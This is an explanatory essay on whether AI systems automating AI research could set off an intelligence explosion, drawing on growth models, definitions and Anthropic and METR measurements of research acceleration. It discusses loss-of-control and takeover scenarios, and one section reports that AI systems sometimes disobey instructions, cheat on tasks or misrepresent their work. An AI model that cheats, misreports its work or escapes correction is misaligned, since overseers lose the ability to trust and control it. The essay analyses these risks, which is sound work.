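# Could AI that speeds up AI research end the world, and does that make AI risk a sound priority?

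## What is claimed, and what do the main terms mean?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to design, code, test and train new AI systems. The companies that build the most advanced systems already use AI for most of their programming, and they aim to automate much more of the research. Some researchers think this could create a feedback loop in which each system helps build a better one sooner. They think the loop could run so fast that people lose control of the systems or die out. If that is a real possibility, it seems to follow that the world should spend more on preventing it.

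Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems come to do most or all of the work of AI research.
2. This makes AI progress accelerate sharply.
3. The acceleration produces systems far beyond human ability faster than people can learn to make them safe.
4. Such systems could bring about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.
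5. More money and people should therefore go to reducing the risk.

Any of these steps can be false even if the earlier ones are true. AI systems might write nearly all the code but still depend on people to choose the research questions. Research might run without people but still slow down because the easy ideas have already been found. Safety research might speed up along with everything else. Very capable systems might follow instructions. Step 5 also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with other things worth preventing, and on how much an extra million dollars would do to prevent it.

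The probabilities of the steps multiply, so someone who gives each of the first four a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 6 percent for all four. A 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe would still be an enormous risk by any ordinary standard, and the chain is only one route to its conclusion. Advanced AI could be dangerous even if it arrives gradually, so someone who rejects step 2 has reason to feel less urgency but may still have reason to worry.

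### From Turing to 2026

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The British statistician I. J. Good described the loop itself in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that a good enough machine could be set to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Whether that led to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the matter.

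Later writers mostly quote a longer version from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make. Quotations often omit his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

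Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, because humanity might also become redundant.

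Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his argument needs a premise he didn't state. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied it in 2010 as the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham (2026), *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This is not guaranteed, because if each improvement is much harder to find than the last, a more intelligent machine may make slower progress than its predecessor did. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raise this objection to Good's argument and add that the loop could also stall for lack of an input that the machines cannot supply.

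Good found it curious that hardly anyone raised the subject outside science fiction, but that has changed. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that preparing for one should be an urgent priority at the highest levels of government. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern neural networks, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, senior figures at two of the companies now automating their own research. They focus on what they call a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code alone. An improved AI system can resume research almost at once, whereas better chips take time to manufacture and install in data centres.

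The names show that people who see the work up close take the idea seriously, but not that the loop will close. Some of the authors also work for companies that benefit when people think their products are momentous. The paper is more cautious than a list of signatories might suggest, calling the evidence preliminary and in places mixed.

### Two meanings of "intelligence explosion"

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it much more strictly, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. A burst that fit ten years of progress into one year and then faded would meet the first definition but not the second.

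Some growth curves reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose that an AI system's capability, on some scale, doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Those times add up to 24 months, so on paper an endless series of doublings fits into two years. Now suppose instead that the doublings take twelve months, six, four, three, and so on (twelve divided by one, two, three, four). Progress again speeds up without limit, but the total time also grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity by any date. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the usual economic models leave out this milder kind of growth, because in those models everything faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time.

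Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. The usual understanding is that the curve fits for a while, perhaps across a huge range of capability, and stops fitting when the process reaches some limit. Taken literally, the strict definition therefore describes a property of a mathematical model, and the most anyone could observe in the world is a period of progress that follows such a curve.

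People use a related phrase, "recursive self-improvement", even less consistently. In a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Whitfill and Cunningham found people using it to mean any feedback from AI systems to their own improvement, feedback strong enough to give faster-than-exponential growth, or fully autonomous improvement. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it in the last of these senses. Ord uses it more broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work. To avoid this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

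An imaginary case shows how much the terms differ. In it, AI systems do nine tenths of AI research. With the same staff and computers, progress speeds up over two years to ten times today's pace, so that a year's worth of advances takes about five weeks, and then it slows down again.

| Term | What has to happen | Does the imaginary case count? |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement (Ord) | AI contributes to the improvement of AI, by any amount | Yes |
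| Recursive self-improvement (Favaro and Clark) | An AI system designs and develops its successor with full autonomy | No, people still do a tenth |
| Self-sustaining acceleration (Cunningham and colleagues) | Progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs | Yes, while the pace is climbing |
| Intelligence explosion (Chan and colleagues) | Years of progress take months or less | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion (Cunningham and colleagues) | Capabilities go to infinity in finite time | No |

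The looser sense of "intelligence explosion" suits the argument about catastrophe better. Step 3 depends on whether AI systems improve faster than people can study, test and restrain them, and a year's progress every five weeks could be enough for that. But the looser sense is vague, and Chan and colleagues concede that they have no precise test for when an intelligence explosion is under way. Two observers of the same twelve months of progress could therefore disagree about whether one had begun.

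### Full automation is not yet acceleration

Steps 1 and 2 are separate claims, though Good treated them as one. If a laboratory replaced all 1,000 of its researchers with AI systems that did the same work at the same speed for the same money, its research would be fully automated but would progress no faster than before.

The laboratory would probably go further. It could run ten times as many AI systems as it once had staff, which would produce a one-time jump in progress. Progress would keep speeding up only if each round of improvements added more research capacity than the growing difficulty of new ideas took away, and that has to be measured. So a company's report that AI systems write most of its code is evidence for step 1 but does not settle step 2. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish research that AI systems could do as well and as cheaply as people from research that they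 actually do, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the jobs.

In a passage included in Cunningham's survey, Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, where a system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, where the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the gains compound. The prosaic version could begin with many people still at work, but how far it could go is disputed. The economist Charles Jones, also in the survey, thinks that the tasks left to people act as weak links that limit overall output, and that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of them are automated. Jones is writing about the whole economy, but the same concern applies inside a laboratory.

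### Extinction and other existential catastrophes

"The end of the world" is a loose phrase for the outcome in step 4, since the planet would survive nearly all of the scenarios that people discuss. The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically" curtail its potential.

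Humanity can survive an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several examples: a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning; a totalitarian regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently; and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. For AI, the corresponding case is that humanity survives but has no real say over its future. A loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down systems that act against their interests, is an existential catastrophe only if it kills everyone or people never recover. Greaves notes that an observer shortly after a takeover could not be certain it was permanent, so it may be impossible to tell with confidence at the time whether it was an existential catastrophe.

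Premature extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so an existential catastrophe must be at least as likely as extinction, and a forecaster's estimate for one should not be read as an estimate for the other. The distinction also affects the ethical case for spending. If that case rests on saving the lives of people alive now, it applies directly to a catastrophe that kills billions, but preventing a permanent, bloodless dictatorship would need a different justification.

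Not everyone agrees that extinction would be so bad, apart from the deaths themselves. People who think the value of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives will naturally think it would be, because extinction prevents all later lives. It is less clear for those who care only about how things go for particular people, or who put relieving suffering far ahead of happiness. Some argue that other species would be better off without humans. Greaves observes that people who hold such views may still regard a tyranny enabled by technology as a catastrophe of the relevant size.

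### Two ways of being consequential

Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could be the most consequential technological development in history, by which they mean how much it would change. People deciding where to give money or what to work on often use "consequential" to mean that effort spent on a problem does an unusual amount of good. Good's estimate of the value, which is huge but could be positive or negative, is about the size of the change. It doesn't show what a donor could do to make the value positive.

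Three factors help determine whether a serious risk is also a sound priority: scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how few resources the problem already gets) and tractability (how much further resources would reduce it). Suppose a rural district has 100,000 dollars to spend on saving lives. Road accidents kill 50 people a year there, and the district already spends 10 million dollars a year on road safety. The extra money would raise that budget by 1 percent and might cut deaths by a tenth of a percent, which is one life every twenty years. Snakebite kills only five people a year, but the clinics have no antivenom, and the same sum would stock them all and save three of the five. A hereditary disease kills 20 people a year and gets no funding, but there is no known way to treat it or reduce the deaths, so the money would achieve nothing. The district would therefore save the most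 lives by spending the money on snakebite, even though it kills the fewest people.

Steps 1 to 4, if they hold, establish that AI risk has great scale. They don't establish how much money and talent the problem already attracts, or whether research done today would be useful for systems that don't exist yet. Even so, Greaves reports the view that existential catastrophes would be so large that anything that lowers their probability by even a tiny amount could plausibly have a very high expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. But acting on this view requires knowing what would lower the probability, and by the same reasoning, a well-meant project that raised it by a tiny amount would do just as much harm.

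## How much could the development of AI change the world?

The scale of AI risk depends partly on how powerful AI turns out to be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that can build itself as a major development in the history of technology. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but there is also an independent argument for the claim, which starts from the role of research in an economy.

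### Research as an input to everything else

Most automation makes one kind of thing cheaper. If households spend 3 percent of their income on clothes, a machine that made clothes for free would let them spend that 3 percent on other things, and that would be most of the gain. An automated researcher could work on looms, crops, vaccines or batteries, and people could keep using each discovery indefinitely. Some discoveries, such as better chips, would also make further research cheaper.

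In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) try to quantify how much AI could change the world. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. The world has roughly ten million researchers, and human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running them falls about tenfold and the stock of chips available to run them grows 2.5-fold.

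As long as AI does only a small share of the world's research, its growth hardly affects the total. But if AI systems ever did as much research as the world's ten million human researchers, even fivefold growth over the following year would add the equivalent of 40 million researchers, compared with 400,000 from the growth in human effort.

Adding researchers does not increase progress proportionally, because the easy discoveries are made first and people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for both effects when they estimate what it would take to fit a hundred years of technological progress, at recent rates, into ten.

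| | Growth in research effort over ten years |
|---|---|
| Human researchers at today's rate | 1.5 times |
| Needed for a century of progress, if research takes only thinking | 600 times |
| Needed after an allowance for slow experiments and scarce equipment | 10,000 times |
| Their conservative scenario, once AI matches human researchers | 10 million times |
| Their aggressive scenario, from the same point | 100 trillion times |

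The conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that there is no software-driven intelligence explosion. So the compressed century, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is more likely than not if nobody agrees to slow down, doesn't depend on such an explosion. The century would still need AI systems that can do almost all the thinking that research requires, which they expect within two decades.

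Two of the inputs are uncertain. The tenfold yearly fall in running costs is based largely on the price of reaching a fixed score on a general-knowledge test, which fell from 20 dollars to 4 cents per million tokens (fragments of text) in under three years. That shows how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper, but original research may not get cheaper at the same rate. The allowance for experiments is also a judgement rather than a measurement. Adding more AI systems can't shorten some experiments, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

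MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI systems could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the remaining ones far better. They add that overall progress is an average across fields, so enough progress in mathematics and computer science could amount to a century's worth overall even if medicine did not advance. The arithmetic is sound, but progress of that kind would not give patients the new drugs they are waiting for.

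### What a compressed century would be like

To illustrate such a pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their decision would have been quite different and much riskier.

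The danger in this picture comes from some things speeding up more than others. If everything sped up tenfold, including human thought, history would run the same course in less time. But even as AI sped up research, people would still need sleep, parliaments would still meet on their usual schedules, and regulators would still learn mostly from mistakes.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say the benefits could include much longer healthy lives, enough wealth to give everyone the living standard of today's billionaires, and better tools for cooperation and government. They also expect industry to expand once robots can build factories and more robots without being limited by human labour. Output might then double every few years or even every few months. Energy would not limit this growth early on, since humanity produces only about 0.01 percent as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight.

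Most of the paper is about problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their owners wanted. Cheaper and more flexible gene synthesis could let more people make engineered pathogens. One lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who might desert him. An automated army and civil service would remove that check, and could keep a regime's values fixed for a very long time. Societies would also have to decide what they owe to AI systems that might be conscious, without an agreed way to tell whether those systems are.

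MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave all of these problems to more capable AI systems. Some of the problems would arrive before AI systems good enough to help, and some solutions are available only for a limited time. For example, rivals can agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but the winner has little reason to agree afterwards.

### When growth feeds on itself

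Faster discovery doesn't necessarily make the economy grow faster, because someone has to pay for the research and turn its results into goods. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model discovery and economic growth together. They start from a standard kind of growth model in which ideas get harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more research. They divide research into sectors, such as software and computer hardware, where advances in one raise productivity in the others.

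In this model, automation strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI systems find better algorithms, which let the same chips do more research, including research on better chips. In the economic loop, AI raises output, some of the extra output goes toward more chips, and those chips run more AI workers. Ordinary investment has diminishing returns, since a second lathe adds little to a workshop with one machinist. If AI can do the machinist's job, however, investment can supply the worker as well as the machine.

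Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same authors for a general audience, puts the condition more simply: each dollar the economy spends on running AI has to return more than a dollar of output. Whether that holds depends on the share of income that goes to labour, how quickly returns to research diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks in each sector that AI performs.

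With historical estimates for the first two, automating just 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough to make growth explosive. Automating 8 percent would double the economy's long-run growth rate without making it explosive. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, and within six years the model reaches a singularity, the point at which output in the model becomes infinite.

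Those six years have no start date, because Davidson and colleagues assume the automation happens and don't predict when. They also assume that more work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage of work on others, a relationship economists call Cobb-Douglas. Suppose that AI performs 13 percent of an industry's tasks, all equally important, and that the amount of AI work rises a thousandfold while the human workforce stays the same. Under Cobb-Douglas, output grows to about two and a half times its original level, and another thousandfold increase multiplies it by about two and a half again. If every unit of output instead required a fixed amount of each task, output wouldn't rise at all, because the people doing the other 87 percent would already be working at full capacity.

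The real economy is probably somewhere in between, and Davidson and colleagues say they consider such bottlenecks important. They show that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but nobody knows how fast that will be. They note that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity, and call their result "a statement about possibility". One of the four researchers, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute but did this research while at the University of Virginia.

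The model shows that explosive growth can't be ruled out just because ideas get harder to find, since automation can outweigh that effect under assumptions economists routinely use. Whether it would in practice depends on how well abundant AI work can make up for scarce human work, experiments and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate also depends on this.

### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the scarce inputs will determine how fast AI changes the world. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

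"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages that people tend to merge when they talk about "AI progress". Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start to use the products, and whole industries reorganise around them. Invention can move very fast without speeding up the other stages much. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before their effect showed clearly in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and they then had to change how they hired, trained and managed people.

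The delay can be even longer where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex models are harder to check. For example, a tool made by the company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

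Learning from the real world is also slow. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect learning to be similarly slow wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug testing to economic policy. Much of the knowledge within a firm is unwritten, so AI systems may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

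They also make an economic argument that once a machine can do a task, the task gets cheap and people move on to work that machines can't yet do. That remaining work becomes more valuable, which is much the same effect that could stop growth in Davidson and colleagues' model.

MacAskill and Moorhouse might answer that AI systems will soon be clever enough to overcome these obstacles. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles lie outside the technology, so an AI system can't remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are plain. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They have kept to their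 general view since then. Their list of main essays, *at a glance*, includes one from June 2026 titled "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't".

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. The comparison with electricity is weakest inside AI companies. A company that automates its own research doesn't have to persuade hospitals, retrain another firm's staff or wait for a regulator. The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore slow AI's effects on the rest of the economy much more than they slow improvements in AI systems.

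### How people use AI so far

Adoption figures can support either side, depending on whether one counts users or hours of use. A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

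The corresponding estimate for labour productivity is a gain of between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Both figures are a quarter of the estimated share of hours worked with AI, as if each of those hours produced 25 percent more. The estimate is therefore closer to a calculation from usage than to an observed rise in national output, and the gain happens only once unless use keeps growing or the tools keep improving.

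The 2025 guide adds figures that support this. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

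These numbers are evidence against the view that releasing a capable chatbot would quickly transform the economy. They are a poor test of MacAskill and Moorhouse's prediction, which applies only once AI matches human researchers. They are also old for a field that changes so fast. Anthropic reports that, in its own work, agents that could write and edit whole files of code did not replace chatbots until 2025 and 2026.

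Investment in AI has grown much faster than its use. Davidson and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, which is more than a tripling every year. This growth is the spending half of their economic loop, but it doesn't show that the other half works, because companies can buy chips expecting revenue that never arrives.

### If growth never becomes explosive

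Much of the claim holds even without an explosion. In Davidson and colleagues' model, AI doubles the long-run growth rate well before it reaches the threshold for one. Over 70 years, an economy growing 2 percent a year becomes four times as large, while one growing 4 percent becomes almost sixteen times as large. The doubling depends on the same generous assumption about tasks. But even if that assumption is too generous, Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast puts AI alongside electricity, which would still make it one of the most consequential things people have made. To call it the most consequential of all, one has to believe that AI will do most of the world's research and that most of the research time won't be spent waiting for experiments.

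Slow adoption also delays benefits more reliably than it delays harms. A new medicine helps millions of people only after trials, approval, manufacture and prescription, whereas a single group could release an engineered pathogen. To deal with catastrophic risks of this kind, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means making societies better able to absorb shocks and adapt to them. This is easier when societies have decades to do it. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge to which automated trading is thought to have contributed, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. They could do so because the markets had survived the crash and there was time to act before another.

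## How much of AI research do AI systems do today?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century begins once AI systems can do almost all the thinking that research requires. AI companies had not reached that point by November 2026. AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading companies and running many of the experiments, but people still chose the research questions and decided what to release.

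### Which stages AI systems do

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divided the research work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. It rated each from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI does everything. Globaia, which publishes charts on AI, reports that Epoch put writing code, reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs at the level where AI leads the work. Choosing what to work on, allocating computing power and deciding what to release are at level 1, where AI helps people think but people decide. No task reached level 5. Epoch calls the ratings best guesses. They describe how companies usually do the work, and AI may be able to do more of it than they show.

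Most of the detailed evidence on the stages in between comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each time it releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so a real training run would not speed up 52-fold. But every model gets the same task, so the larger speedups do show that the models have improved at it.

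AI systems can also design experiments once someone has set the goal. In one Anthropic project on supervising AI systems, Claude agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Chan and colleagues mention an automated pipeline that generated its own ideas, tested them and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They also report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

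Judging what to do next seems to be harder for AI systems. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the person's. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for Anthropic's best model five months earlier. But Anthropic had picked moments when the person's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other cases where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

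### The companies' own figures

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the figure at 90 percent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which covers 378 kinds of task and uses Epoch's scale from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "collaborates" at level 3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at level 4, completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Globaia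 lists the figures for March to July as 1, 3, 12, 14 and 22 percent. In August, more than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Claude also produced the ratings. Anthropic compared them with ratings by its staff and found that they matched exactly 59 percent of the time and were within one level 97 percent of the time. The 97 percent is weak evidence of accuracy, because almost all the work is at level 3 or 4, and a rater who gave every task a 3 would rarely be off by more than one level. Two employees rating the same task agreed exactly only 35 percent of the time, so the 26 percent depends on a boundary that even the people doing the work find hard to place. The rise since March is more informative, because a vague boundary should affect every month in much the same way.

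Other companies have said less. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that it uses AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", and Google as saying that it uses AI to some degree in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. Both statements could be true of a company whose staff only ask a chatbot for suggestions, so they can't be compared with a share of merged code or of tasks that AI leads. Each company also produced its own figures, which outsiders have little means of checking.

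### Why more code need not mean faster progress

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

METR (2026) estimated how much eight times as much code would raise a researcher's output if each line were as useful as before. Suppose the researcher used to spend half their time coding, and more code can partly make up for a shortage of other work (the Cobb-Douglas assumption in Davidson and colleagues' model of growth). Output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. In every model METR tried, output more than doubled.

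But the extra lines of code may be less useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that otherwise wouldn't have happened. If nobody would have thought it worth four years of an engineer's time, the company didn't gain four years' worth of value. Partly for this reason, METR (2026) separates gains in speed from gains in value in its survey of how people use AI at work.

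Even if AI doubles how much researchers get done, the pace of progress may not double. Suppose a team has enough computing power to test 20 ideas a week. If AI helps it write code for 160 ideas, the team can still test only 20, so the only gain is being able to pick the best ones. Anthropic has already run into a similar limit, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

The multiples that people quote for Anthropic measure quite different things.

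| Multiple | What it compares | How it was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Code merged per engineer per day, mid-2026 against 2024 | A count of lines |
| 4 | Staff output with Mythos Preview against output with no AI, March 2026 | Median estimate of 130 employees |
| 12 | Staff output with the best internal model against output with no AI, October 2026 | Informal polls and interviews |
| About 2 | Pace at which the models improve, October 2026 against March 2024 to October 2025 | METR's judgement from internal data |

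The staff estimates are the weakest of these. Anthropic itself expects the true gain in March was somewhat below 4. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of the company's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty people have in estimating such things accurately. The twelvefold figure, from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is double what employees had reported a few months earlier.

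### What the models can do

Researchers can also look for acceleration by measuring what the models can do. METR gives AI agents software tasks of many different lengths, based on how long a skilled person would take, and finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. It calls this length the agent's time horizon. Claude Opus 3, from March 2024, had a time horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, two years later, reached 12 hours. Time horizons have doubled roughly every four months in recent years, compared with every seven months before that.

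An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so it can't be trusted with 12 hours of work. The horizon is much shorter if more reliability is required. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 percent.

The measure also stops working when models get too good for the tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it hard to put an upper limit on the model's ability. When only a few long tasks remain, one extra success or failure can move the estimate by hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and by April 2026 the best model had reached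 about 17 hours.

The true horizon could be much longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher points out that agents have written a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The results were imperfect, but such projects would take a person weeks or months. The projects were also very well specified, like METR's own tasks. A longer horizon on such tasks doesn't show that an agent can do work that nobody can check straight away, such as choosing a good research question.

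The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, so it doesn't rely on one set of tasks. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them, which lets it compare models tested on different benchmarks. It set the scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. The best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, an average of about 14 points a year.

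Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This result is not evidence that AI systems are accelerating their own development, because a new kind of model can speed up progress even if people did all the research behind it.

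### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Researchers need data from inside a company to separate the causes. METR got such data from Anthropic between August and October 2026, including test scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews with staff. In its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

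The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Globaia reports that scores on it rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, mainly by assisting researchers. AI systems working alone can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

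Anthropic had published lower estimates than METR's. It reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times with Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

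There are also good reasons to doubt the doubling. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two that METR itself gives. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, making a normal pace afterwards look fast. Including other companies' models lowers the speed-up from 1.9 to 1.4. METR thinks the lower number may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has since been catching up. It may be too low if those rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests. If only released models are counted, the scores could also reflect a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the pace otherwise unchanged.

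Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR, which takes no payment from AI companies but gets model access from them.

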